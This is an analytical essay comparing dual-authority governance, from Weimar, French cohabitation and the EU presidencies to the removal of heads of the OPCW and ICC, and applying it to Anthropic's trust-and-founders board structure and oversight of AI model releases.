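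In March 1930 the last broad coalition broke up. President Paul von Hindenburg had Heinrich Brüning form a minority government, which announced from the start that it would rule by decree if parliament refused to support it, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Brüning Cabinet (March 30, 1930)*. In July, according to Weimarer Republik's chronology *July 1930*, the Reichstag rejected the government's budget bill by 256 votes to 193, and the president put a modified version into force by decree. Two days later the Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 votes to 221. The president then dissolved the Reichstag and reissued the decree.

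The Reichstag and the president had each used a power that the constitution gave them, but the president acted last, and no higher authority could decide whether he was allowed to use his power that way. In the election that followed, the Nazis rose from under 3 percent of the vote to 18. In December the Social Democrats voted against repealing new decrees because repeal could have led to another dissolution, Weimarer Republik notes. The Reichstag could still repeal decrees but no longer dared to. It had passed 98 laws in 1930, and the government issued 42 emergency decrees in 1931, according to Schneider (1953).

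By September 1932 the Reichstag could not even remove a chancellor. It voted 512 to 42 against Franz von Papen, but President Paul von Hindenburg had already signed an order dissolving it, so Papen stayed in office. Hindenburg replaced him in December and appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor in January 1933.

Weimar's president-parliamentary constitution did its damage in 1930, when it let a government carry on without a parliamentary majority instead of making it find one. After the July 1932 election, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats, so the democratic parties could not have formed a majority under any rules. The constitution did not create the Depression or the hatred of the republic on the far left and far right.

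### Cohabitation in France and Poland

France had rival mandates in 1986, when the right won the parliamentary election two years before the end of President François Mitterrand's term. Elgie (2010) defines this situation, called cohabitation, as a president and prime minister from opposing parties, with the president's party not represented in the cabinet. Cohabitation happened again from 1993 to 1995 and from 1997 to 2002.

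Mitterrand appointed Jacques Chirac, the right's leader, because the new majority in the National Assembly would have voted out anyone else. Once Chirac was in office, Mitterrand could not dismiss him. The constitution leaves national policy to the government and makes the president head of the armed forces and negotiator of treaties, so Chirac ran domestic affairs. Their powers overlapped in foreign policy, and both men went to the 1986 summit of the big industrial democracies in Tokyo. Mitterrand could have dissolved the Assembly, but voters might have returned the same majority, and he could not have dissolved it again for a year.

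Voters settled the larger dispute in 1988, when Mitterrand beat Chirac in the presidential election and then dissolved the Assembly. In 2000 the French cut the president's term from seven years to five, the same as the Assembly's, which made cohabitation much less likely.

Poland shows what can happen when the division of tasks is vague. In October 2008 President Lech Kaczyński wanted to attend a European Union summit. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, considered this the government's business and refused him the government plane. Kaczyński chartered one and went anyway. In May 2009 the constitutional court ruled that the government decides Poland's position, though the president may attend. The dispute was undignified, but a court could settle it, and both men accepted the ruling.

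Elgie found no significant effect of cohabitation on the survival of democracy, but his estimates range from slightly safer to seven times as dangerous, so they cannot rule out a real risk. According to *Explaining the onset of cohabitation*, cohabitation mostly arises where it is easiest to manage, such as under weak presidents, which may explain the mild record. One young democracy did collapse during cohabitation. In Niger, a premier-presidential country, the president and prime minister paralysed each other until the army took over in January 1996.

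France has had a different problem since 2024. No bloc has a majority in the Assembly, so prime ministers have struggled to pass budgets and several have fallen, but no rival authority claims to be the government. Kim calls this divided minority government and found it in about 53 percent of the years he studied, compared with 13 percent for cohabitation. It brought more turnover at the top but was associated with higher levels of democracy. Similarly, an AI company or agency that often changes its head may be slow and annoying to deal with but not in danger.

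### The European Union's two presidents

The European Union's two presidents get their mandates mostly from governments, which makes them a closer model for an international AI body than heads of state elected by voters. The president of the European Commission leads the EU's executive, which has about 32,000 staff and proposes EU laws. The president of the European Council chairs the meetings of national leaders and has a small office. The leaders elect the Council president and nominate the Commission president, whom the European Parliament must approve. Neither president can dismiss the other.

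The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission have fairly distinct tasks inside the Union, but their roles overlap abroad. Under the treaty, the Council president represents the Union "at his level" on foreign and security policy, while the Commission represents it on most other subjects, such as trade. Actual meetings cover both. The first pair to serve under the present treaty, Herman Van Rompuy and José Manuel Barroso, agreed to attend the big summits together and decide beforehand who would speak on what.

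On 6 April 2021 Charles Michel, then president of the European Council, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, visited President Erdoğan in Ankara. Michel took the only chair beside Erdoğan's, and von der Leyen sat on a sofa. Michel's protocol staff argued that his office ranked first. Von der Leyen later told the European Parliament that she was treated this way because she was a woman. Turkey's foreign minister said the seating followed the European side's wishes. Much of the agenda, including the customs union and money for refugees, fell within the Commission's field, so dividing authority by subject would not have justified the arrangement.

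Jean-Claude Juncker, von der Leyen's predecessor, proposed in 2017 that one person hold both posts, though national leaders showed little interest. The treaty does not forbid it, and outsiders would have one person to call. But that person would propose the Union's laws and also chair the leaders who are supposed to set its direction.

The presidencies of the European Commission and the European Council remain separate. António Costa became European Council president in December 2024, on the day von der Leyen's second Commission took office. Since then the Commission, the larger institution, has often prevailed where the two roles overlap. When European leaders went to the White House in August 2025 to discuss Ukraine's security, von der Leyen represented the Union and Costa did not attend, although foreign policy at that level is formally his office's responsibility. Staff, money and expertise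 tend to decide who leads when the treaty text does not. If an AI agency had a political chair and a technical director-general, governments would probably contact whichever of them had staff who could explain the model.

The rivalry between the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission has done little lasting harm, because the same national leaders choose the first and nominate the second. They can restrain either president or deny them another term.

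### Sharing the top job on purpose

Some institutions deliberately split the top job between two sides that don't trust each other to hold it alone. Northern Ireland's government has a first minister and a deputy first minister, in practice one unionist and one nationalist. Despite their titles, they have equal powers, and if one resigns, the other loses office too.

Either side in Northern Ireland can therefore bring down the government by walking out. Sinn Féin did so in 2017 over a bungled energy subsidy, and the Democratic Unionists did so in 2022 over post-Brexit trade rules. Each time it took two or three years to restore the government. From the end of 1999, when the arrangement began, to February 2024, Northern Ireland had no functioning government for about ten years in total, while civil servants or ministers in London did the minimum. Yet the settlement ended most of a conflict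 that had killed about 3,500 people, and large-scale violence has not returned.

Cyprus's 1960 constitution gave the Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president separate vetoes over defence and foreign affairs, and required tax laws to win a majority of each community's legislators. Turkish Cypriot members blocked the tax laws to force progress on other promises. In 1963 the president proposed removing the vetoes. Fighting broke out, and the joint government ended.

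Pairing leaders causes less conflict when they only chair meetings. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in poorer countries, has 24 board members, half from developed and half from developing countries, and each half supplies a co-chair. This reassures both blocs that nobody will rig the agenda, but it doesn't make them agree. In July 2018 a board meeting approved no projects, and the executive director resigned. At the time, the board needed consensus for every decision. A year later it adopted a rule that lets a four-fifths majority decide when consensus fails, with protection for each bloc. The rule helped with deadlock, which the co-chairs could not solve.

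Companies sometimes have two chief executives. Marc Feigen, Michael Jenkins and Anton Warendh reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2022 that 87 such companies returned 9.5 percent a year to shareholders under joint leadership, compared with 6.9 percent for the relevant indexes. Selection bias probably inflates the pairs' results, because boards tend to try this when they have two excellent candidates, and pairs that quarrel soon split up. In April 2020, the German software company SAP dropped the arrangement after six months, saying the pandemic called for clearer leadership.

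Ryan Krause, Richard Priem and Leonard Love found in 2015 that companies with two chief executives did better when one had somewhat more power than the other, though a very large gap was harmful. This suggests that the problem may be dividing power equally. Unlike a Weimar president and Reichstag, co-chief executives also have a board that can overrule or dismiss both.

### When two authorities can check each other without fighting

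These cases are few and very different from one another, so they can only suggest conditions under which two authorities can coexist peacefully. Nobody has tested those conditions on AI institutions.

It helps to divide authority by type of decision rather than by subject. Europe's presidents divide their responsibilities into trade and security, but a powerful AI model concerns both. One body could decide whether a model is safe to release and another could decide who runs the organisation, with little doubt about which kind of decision they faced. Only one of the two should be able to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, would answer to two bodies if the Foundation and the company's board could both dismiss him directly.

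Some decisions will still fall between the two authorities, so a rule should name in advance a judge who is independent of both. The Polish court took seven months to rule on a seat at a summit, which is far too long to leave an AI release undecided. The rule should therefore also say what happens while a case is pending, such as holding back the model in question.

Neither authority should be able to dismiss the other or cut off its resources at will. Hindenburg's power to dissolve the Reichstag made the Reichstag's other powers useless. The French president can also dissolve parliament, but not twice within a year, and voters choose the new members. A safety body is easier to weaken because a company can do so without abolishing it. The company can delay the documents the body needs, cut its budget or deny it the computing power to run its own tests. A budget fixed for several years and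 a legal right to information would protect the body better than an impressive title.

If neither body can remove the other, somebody else must be able to remove a bad member of either one, as Europe's national leaders can by refusing a second term. Good habits can make up for weak rules, but they take time to form. Austria's president has had the legal power to dismiss the government since 1929, but no president since 1945 has used it against a government with a parliamentary majority. A new AI agency would have no such tradition.

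## Who would prevail at Anthropic, the trust or the founders?

Anthropic has had two such authorities since its stock market listing in November 2026. A trust elects most of the directors, the founders elect the rest, and neither can remove the other. On paper the trust would win a serious dispute, but only by one seat on the board, and the company's staff could decide who fills that seat.

### Five classes of share

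Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. The buyers got a claim on the profits but almost no say in how the company is run. Anthropic had set out this structure, with its five classes of share, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits? |
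|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of every general vote, including the election of the other three directors | No |
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | The other 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
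| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few specified matters | No |

The trust and the founders vote on different matters. The founders' share carries no vote on the trust's four seats, and the trust's share carries none on mergers or shareholder proposals. The founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A holder voted against them, and issuing more shares would not change that.

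The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not in the group, although Anthropic says in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) that it is still fair to call him a co-founder. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven own about 240 million Class A shares each, which comes to roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity and will keep the voting rights when they do.

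Outside investors lost their seat on the board in the change. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, holders of preferred shares used to elect one director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The general vote now fills that seat too, so in practice the founders choose the director. But investors had a chance to object, because the company asked its shareholders to approve the founders' share beforehand, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

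### What limits the trust and the founders

The trust does not fully control one of its four seats, which belongs to a "designated" director. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a staff vote, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) also reports, from the final prospectus, that one seat needs extra approval.

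Listed companies normally must have only independent directors on their nominating committees. Nasdaq exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* She is the company's president, chairs its board and is the chief executive's sister. So an exemption based on the trust's control of the board lets a founder help contest the trust's choices.

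The trust has five seats, four of which were filled at the listing. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after giving the nominating committee advance notice. Three trustees who agree could therefore reshape the trust within about a year.

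The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

A majority of the founders still in the group, which is four while all seven remain, must agree on how to direct the founders' share of the votes. Without a majority, the share splits in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A holders favour a candidate by 60 to 40 while the founders are deadlocked, the founders' votes also divide 60 to 40, and the public decides the election. This is the only way ordinary shareholders can win a contested vote while the founders' share exists.

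The founders' 50.1 percent share of the votes lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the group for 90 days. Until then it does not shrink as founders leave, so if only three were left, two of them could direct the whole share.

Afterwards the Class A holders would elect the three directors whom the founders elect now, and the board would become staggered, with three-year terms. This would slow down a hostile investor, who could not win a majority of the board anyway as long as the trust elects four directors. It might also slow down the trust, because under Delaware law shareholders can normally remove directors from a staggered board only for misconduct or a similar cause, unless the charter provides otherwise. If the trust lost the right to remove its directors at will, it would have to wait up to three years to replace a bad director.

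### Can shareholders end the trust?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the law professor John Morley and two of Anthropic's outside lawyers, Berger and Simmerman, explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The paper calls this a kind of failsafe, and the required majority was to grow over time. Before the listing, it was reportedly 85 percent.

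The company's charter contained no such power. According to loops, who read the version in force in October, the trust's share could become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. The failsafe therefore had to be in the separate trust agreement, whose rules shareholders could rewrite even though they could not cancel the trust's share.

It is unclear whether the 85 percent threshold survived the listing. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as now very hard to change without substantial agreement from several parties, which may mean that a change takes more than a shareholder vote. If the threshold is 85 percent of the general vote, outside investors cannot reach it alone, because they have at most 49.9 percent. The founders, with 50.1 percent, would need another 34.9 points, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes, some of which they own.

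So the listing made the trust safer from investors acting alone, but left it exposed to investors and founders acting together. When the founders' share lapses, investors alone could again reach 85 percent.

People disagree about whether a failsafe is good. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written well before the listing, treats it as a reason to doubt that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. Fried and Reiter, in a Harvard Law paper described by Fortune (2026), count the same power in Anthropic's favour and consider its structure better than OpenAI's, whose investors have no such "kill switch". Which view is right depends on whether five trustees or several million shareholders are more likely to make a disastrous mistake. I expect the shareholders' mistake to be worse when a product could harm people who own no shares, since those people have no vote.

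### Counting the votes

No dispute between the trust and the founders has come to a vote, so the outcomes below are inferences from the rules. They assume that Dario Amodei, the chief executive and one of the three directors the founders elect, has the support of the other two. They also assume that Delaware's default rules for board meetings apply, though a company can change them.

| Situation | For dismissal | Against | Result |
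|---|---|---|---|
| All seats filled, and the trust's four directors agree | 4 | 3 | Dismissed |
| All seats filled, and one of the four refuses | 3 | 4 | Stays, unless the trust can replace that director |
| One trust seat vacant, and everyone votes | 3 | 3 | Stays |
| One trust seat vacant, and the chief executive leaves the meeting | 3 | 2 | Dismissed |
| The trust has replaced three directors, but the designated one supports the chief executive | 3 | 4 | Stays, unless staff back the trust |

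Suppose the trust wants the chief executive dismissed and all board seats are filled. The trustees cannot dismiss him themselves, so they have to persuade their four directors, who are legally bound to use their own judgment. If all four agree, they can dismiss him by 4 votes to 3 without proving misconduct. If one refuses, the trust can replace that director and the board can vote again, unless that director is the designated one.

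Amodei would probably still be a director after losing the job of chief executive, because the founders' share elects his seat. His successor would have to run the company with Amodei on the board, much as John Major governed with Thatcher on the backbenches.

**If one trust seat is vacant, the board can split 3 to 3.** Anthropic was in this position in late October because the trust had not replaced Jay Kreps, a director who resigned in May. Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held the trust's other seats, and the two Amodeis and Razavi held the remaining three.

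Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. He plainly has a conflict in a vote on his own job, so a tied motion to remove him would fail. It is unconfirmed whether the charter that took effect with the listing includes the tie-break. The tie-break makes no difference to any attempt to stop him, because a tied motion fails anyway. It matters when he needs the board's approval, for example for a large contract, because it would let him win a tied vote.

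The quorum for a Delaware board is normally a majority of all its seats, including empty ones, so four of Anthropic's seven directors must attend. The trust's three directors could not hold a valid meeting alone, and the other three could block one by staying away. But if all six came and Amodei left before the vote on his job, the trust's side would win by 3 to 2. The trust can avoid these problems by filling its empty seat promptly, although its four trustees could split evenly over whom to appoint.

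**The trust tries to replace its own directors, and the committee objects.** Suppose all four of the trust's directors start siding with management. The trust can replace three of them on its own authority, but it still loses 4 to 3 because the designated director remains. If the committee refuses to let that director go, the staff decide. The trust could avoid the staff vote by alleging misconduct, but agreeing with the chief executive doesn't count as misconduct.

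In an all-out dispute, the trust fully controls three seats, the founders control three, and the staff may settle the seventh. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023. Anthropic's staff may care more about safety, and a secret ballot would put less pressure on them than an open letter did at OpenAI. But they would be deciding the fate of their own managers, and many own shares that would probably fall in value if the founders lost.

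Even a board that won the vote would need the company's suppliers. Zinner reports that Anthropic had about $70.7 billion in commitments, mostly for computing, falling due in the 12 months after September. Google is still offering $10 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and AMD up to $2.5 billion, tied to the delivery and use of its chips. Zinner points out that such contracts do not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. But a supplier can have influence that does not depend on a vote, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023.

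### Is the trust independent, and can it stop a release?

During OpenAI's crisis, worried investors and clients asked Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, TIME reported. That assurance is out of date, because the trust was then still gaining its board seats in stages, and its directors can now dismiss a chief executive in an afternoon.

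Anthropic argues that each part of the structure protects the mission from a different danger. The trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors, as Anthropic (2026) stressed when Bernanke joined, so they have no financial reason to approve a risky product. The founders' votes keep investors from forcing a change of course. Anthropic describes the founders in its prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

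Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts" on their character. He also noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. That doubt has weakened, because only Shah remains of the first five. The trustees themselves chose the current replacements, though people who pick their own successors tend to pick people like themselves.

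Secrecy is a stronger objection. Shortly before the prospectus came out, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, described a trust that could block important decisions under undisclosed provisions. loops asked Anthropic to publish both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement, which might restrict the trust's choice of directors. The prospectus has since disclosed some details, such as how long trustees serve. But outsiders cannot judge how secure the trust is unless they know exactly who can amend it and by what majority.

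Frazier also objects that he has seen no explicit rule that the board decides whether to release a powerful but dangerous model. Delaware law puts a company's business under the direction of its board, so Anthropic's directors could overrule managers on a release without such a rule. But they would have to learn of the danger and find four votes before the release, or the managers' decision would stand. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has an express power to halt a release.

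Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, both elected by the trust. Giving them an express power to delay a release until the full board votes would address much of Frazier's objection. A delay would cost more now that the company is listed. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing shows who can pause a release, but advises investors to test whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target.

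### A parliament with reserved seats

Anthropic's chief executive has the same parliamentary relationship to the board as the chief executive of an ordinary company. Neither the trust nor the founders can dismiss him directly, so he does not answer to two separate powers, as a Weimar chancellor answered to the president and the Reichstag.

The trust's majority on the board lasts only as long as the directors in it stay loyal, and one director's change of mind is enough to end it. Poland's Communists lost a larger majority this way. In 1989 they agreed to partly free elections in which they and their allies were guaranteed 65 percent of the seats in the main chamber. Solidarity, the opposition movement, won every seat it was allowed to contest there but was still in the minority. Then two small parties allied with the Communists changed sides, and by September Poland had a government led by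 Solidarity.

The trust is better placed than the Polish Communists were because it can replace three of its four directors at any time. In other respects, Anthropic's governance is not much like a parliament. The public elects neither side. The chief executive belongs to the group that elects the minority of directors, as if a prime minister helped choose the opposition. The staff vote is a kind of referendum, but the voters work for one of the parties.

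The outcome of a real dispute would probably depend on how quickly it had to be settled. If the trust had its seats filled and months to prepare, it should win, because it can replace reluctant directors and line up a successor. In a sudden crisis over a model about to be released, the founders have the advantage, because they run the company, know more than the directors, and win if the trust's four directors cannot agree in time.

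## How do international organisations choose and dismiss their heads?

Few international organisations can dismiss their heads as easily as Anthropic's board can dismiss its chief executive. Governments argue at length about who should lead these organisations but often write no rule for dismissing the person they choose.

Four bodies illustrate the range of rules for choosing and dismissing heads: the European Commission, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Criminal Court (ICC). The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The OPCW oversees the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants. The ICC tries people for war crimes and crimes against humanity. Its judges choose a president, but its prosecutor runs a separate office that decides whom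 to investigate.

| | IAEA director general | OPCW director-general | ICC prosecutor | European Commission president |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who puts candidates forward? | Member governments | Member governments; the 41-member Executive Council recommends one | Member states, or the candidates themselves | The EU's national leaders propose one |
| Who approves? | Two thirds of the Board of Governors, then the General Conference | The Conference of all members | More than half of all member states, by secret ballot | More than half of all members of the European Parliament |
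| Term | Four years, renewable without limit | Four years, renewable once | Nine years, not renewable | Five years, renewable |
| Can members remove the head? | No procedure | No procedure in the treaty, but they did it in 2002 | Yes, for "serious misconduct", serious breach of duty or inability to do the job | Yes, for any reason, but only with the whole Commission |
| By what vote? | None set | Two thirds of the yes and no votes, in 2002 | More than half of all member states, by secret ballot | Two thirds of the votes cast, and more than half of all members |

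The threshold for appointing a head can be as demanding as the threshold for removing one. In July 2009 the IAEA's board chose Yukiya Amano of Japan by 23 votes to 11, with one abstention. He needed two thirds of the votes cast for or against, so 23 was exactly enough. He would have lost if the abstaining member had voted against him.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

The OPCW's first director-general was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. In May 2000 the member states unanimously gave him a second term, which was to run until May 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed, accusing him of poor financial management and of launching initiatives without consulting members. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have sent his inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war.

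The United States asked José Bustani, the director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to resign, and he refused. In March 2002 the Executive Council voted on a motion of no confidence in him. It got 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, far short of the required two thirds of all Council members. The United States then called a special session of the full membership, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

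The abstentions decided the outcome because the rule counted only yes and no votes. The 48 yes votes were 87 percent of the 55 counted, but they came from only about a third of the OPCW's roughly 145 members. Under the ICC's rule, the motion would have needed 73 votes, and Bustani would have kept his job.

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva, which hears employment complaints from staff of many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful. The tribunal reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, and that letting members end it at will would expose every such head to political pressure. It awarded him his pay for the rest of the term and 50,000 euros in moral damages. But his successor, Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina, had already been in office for a year and remained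 there. The governments that wanted Bustani out had succeeded, at a cost of about three years' salary shared among all the members.

### Four attempts to remove the Commission

The European Parliament can dismiss the European Commission by a motion of censure, even without misconduct. A successful motion removes all the commissioners. A party that objects only to President von der Leyen would therefore have to remove its own commissioners along with her. National leaders would then propose her successor.

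Members of the European Parliament voted on four such motions between July 2025 and January 2026. The first, from members of the hard right, concerned von der Leyen's undisclosed text messages with the head of the drug company Pfizer during the pandemic. In October the right-wing Patriots group and the Left group each brought a motion, both partly about trade policy. The fourth, also from the Patriots, concerned a trade agreement with South America.

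| Motion | For | Against | Abstained | In favour, as a share of yes and no votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July 2025 | 175 | 360 | 18 | 33% |
| 9 October 2025, Patriots | 179 | 378 | 37 | 32% |
| 9 October 2025, Left | 133 | 383 | 78 | 26% |
| 22 January 2026, Patriots | 165 | 390 | 10 | 30% |

Von der Leyen would have survived each of these votes even if removing her had required a simple majority instead of two-thirds, because her defenders outnumbered her opponents by at least two to one.

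The two-thirds rule would matter in a more evenly divided parliament, because a majority large enough to approve a Commission can be too small to remove it. *The Centre Is Holding* (2026), a study by the Swedish research institute Sieps, reports that Parliament approved von der Leyen's present Commission in November 2024 by 370 votes to 282, with 36 abstentions. If the same 370 members later voted to remove the Commission and the same 282 voted to keep it, the motion would fail, because 370 is only 57 percent of the yes and no votes.

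The threat of censure has still led one Commission to resign. In January 1999 a motion against Jacques Santer's Commission failed by 232 votes to 293. Two months later a committee of independent experts published a damning report on fraud and favouritism, the Socialists withdrew their support, and the whole Commission resigned before Parliament could vote again. Members of Parliament also use the procedure to bargain. Before the vote in July 2025, the Socialists obtained a promise that the EU's next long-term budget would keep the fund for jobs and social programmes.

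### The removal of Karim Khan

The ICC's member states elected the British barrister Karim Khan as prosecutor in February 2021, with 72 votes in the second round. They removed him on 24 July 2026, with 82 votes.

A woman on the staff of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denies. *International Criminal Court Prosecutor Karim Khan dismissed* (Global Issues, 2026) reports what followed. In November 2024 the court asked the UN's internal oversight office to investigate. Khan went on leave in May 2025, and his two deputies took over. A panel of judicial experts delivered its conclusions in March 2026. In June the Bureau, a smaller committee of the member states, suspended him and referred the case to all the member states. *Removing the ICC Prosecutor?* (Vasiliev, 2026) explains that the Bureau did so by a two-thirds vote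 of those present and voting.

Removing Khan took 20 months from the request for an investigation, while South Korea took less than four to impeach and remove President Yoon. Khan spent the first six of the 20 months running the office where his accuser and the likely witnesses worked. ABC News' *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (2026) describes documents alleging that he tried to stop the woman from pursuing her complaint. Suspending him immediately would have protected the evidence better, but if immediate suspension were the rule, an unfounded accusation could sideline an inconvenient prosecutor for over a year.

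Khan's opponents needed the votes of 63 of the court's 125 member states to remove him. A motion to make removal harder failed on the morning of the vote. Removing one of the court's judges takes two thirds of all member states, or 84 votes, after the other judges have recommended it. Under that rule, the vote to remove Khan would have fallen two short. The court's founders may have wanted judges to be safer than prosecutors, but a prosecutor who investigates heads of government makes at least as many enemies as a judge does.

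The case became entangled with one such investigation. In May 2024 Khan had asked for arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and for Hamas leaders, according to Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026). The United States imposed sanctions on him after the court issued warrants. His supporters argued that the warrants were at stake in the removal vote. The Palestinian ambassador to the Netherlands, whose government wants the warrants enforced, rejected that account. The ballot was secret, so nobody can show why any state voted as it did. Removing Khan did not affect the warrants because only the judges can withdraw them, which limits what a government could gain by getting rid of a prosecutor.

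Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court, called the proceedings "outlandish". Khan's lawyers also objected to the procedure, and one announced a challenge to the decision by every legal means available. Khan cannot appeal, but he can complain to the tribunal in Geneva that ruled for Bustani. His case looks weaker than Bustani's, because the court's statute does provide for removal and specifies the grounds and the majority required. Even if he won, he would probably receive compensation rather than get his job back.

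The two deputies still lead the office. According to the ICC's *Bureau of the Assembly of States Parties launches procedure for the election*, candidates can apply until 31 January 2027, a committee will then assess them, and investigators will take confidential misconduct reports about them. Civil society groups had criticised the shallow background checks before Khan's election. The member states plan to vote in December 2027, when the deputies will have been in charge for about two and a half years.

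### Choosing a UN Secretary-General in two stages

The United Nations splits the choice of its head between two bodies. Governments nominate candidates, the Security Council recommends one, and the General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, makes the appointment. A recommendation needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members and no veto from any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States). The other ten members serve two-year terms and have no veto.

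The UN General Assembly formally has the final say on who becomes Secretary-General, but by custom the Security Council sends it only one name. The Assembly has never rejected the Council's choice, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). In this respect, the Assembly resembles the shareholders of an ordinary company.

António Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026. As of 5 December the Council had held ten secret straw polls on his successor without agreeing on anyone. In a straw poll members mark each of the eight candidates "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In recent rounds the permanent members have used red ballots, so a candidate can learn that two of them object but not, officially, which two. These are the 30 November results for the four leading candidates, as reported in ABC News' *UN still hasn't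 agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among the "discourage" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan, who runs the UN's trade and development body, has led in nearly every round, but Nusseibeh may be closer to winning. If the one permanent member that opposes Nusseibeh switched to supporting her, she would have nine votes and no veto. Grynspan already has more votes than she needs, but she would have to persuade two permanent members to support her or abstain, because a single veto can block a candidate whom 11 governments support.

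The vetoes also influence who runs and who stays in the race. Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026) says that the ninth poll, ten days earlier, had reportedly shown every candidate opposed by at least two permanent members. *UN Security Council's ninth straw poll brings no resolution in race* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the American ambassador then called on candidates without enough support to step aside. A politician who has publicly criticised Washington, Beijing or Moscow has little reason to enter. Most of this year's field are long-serving UN insiders or people little known outside diplomacy, as one would expect if candidates need to avoid offending any of five governments.

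Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group told Reuters that the method was not a rational way to choose the world's chief diplomat, but that it might be necessary to get a leader the big powers will listen to. Guterres insists that his successor must be independent of powerful states, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026). He fell out with Washington and Moscow, and critics blame this for his lack of influence. But a Secretary-General with whom all five permanent members are comfortable is unlikely to press any of them hard.

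The UN Charter has no rule for a vacancy in the office of Secretary-General. A former UN official told Reuters that basic operations would continue, but nobody could make senior appointments or handle the budget. Diplomats have discussed appointing an under-secretary-general as caretaker or temporarily extending Guterres's term. The one precedent for an extension against a veto is from 1950, when the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General. The General Assembly extended his term by three years on its own authority, by 46 votes to 5 with 8 abstentions. The Soviet government then refused to deal with him, and in 1952 he announced his resignation.

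A long vacancy would suit any government that prefers a weak UN, much as the World Trade Organization's empty appeals court suits countries that have lost a case.

### Money, exit and pressure from outside

National legislators who want to remove a prime minister need enough votes, but a government that pays a large part of an international organisation's budget can also use its funding as leverage to remove the head. In 2002 the United States paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget, and many delegates feared that it would stop paying or leave if Bustani stayed as director-general. The United States won the vote to dismiss him, and this fear helps explain the 43 abstentions.

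Funders can sometimes force out a head without a vote. In 2007 a committee found that Paul Wolfowitz, the president of the World Bank, had broken the Bank's rules by arranging a large pay rise for his partner, who worked there. The United States, the biggest shareholder, backed him. But European governments, which supplied much of the money that the Bank lends to the poorest countries, were negotiating their next contributions and made it clear that they had lost confidence in him. He resigned in May, and the Bank's directors never voted on dismissing him.

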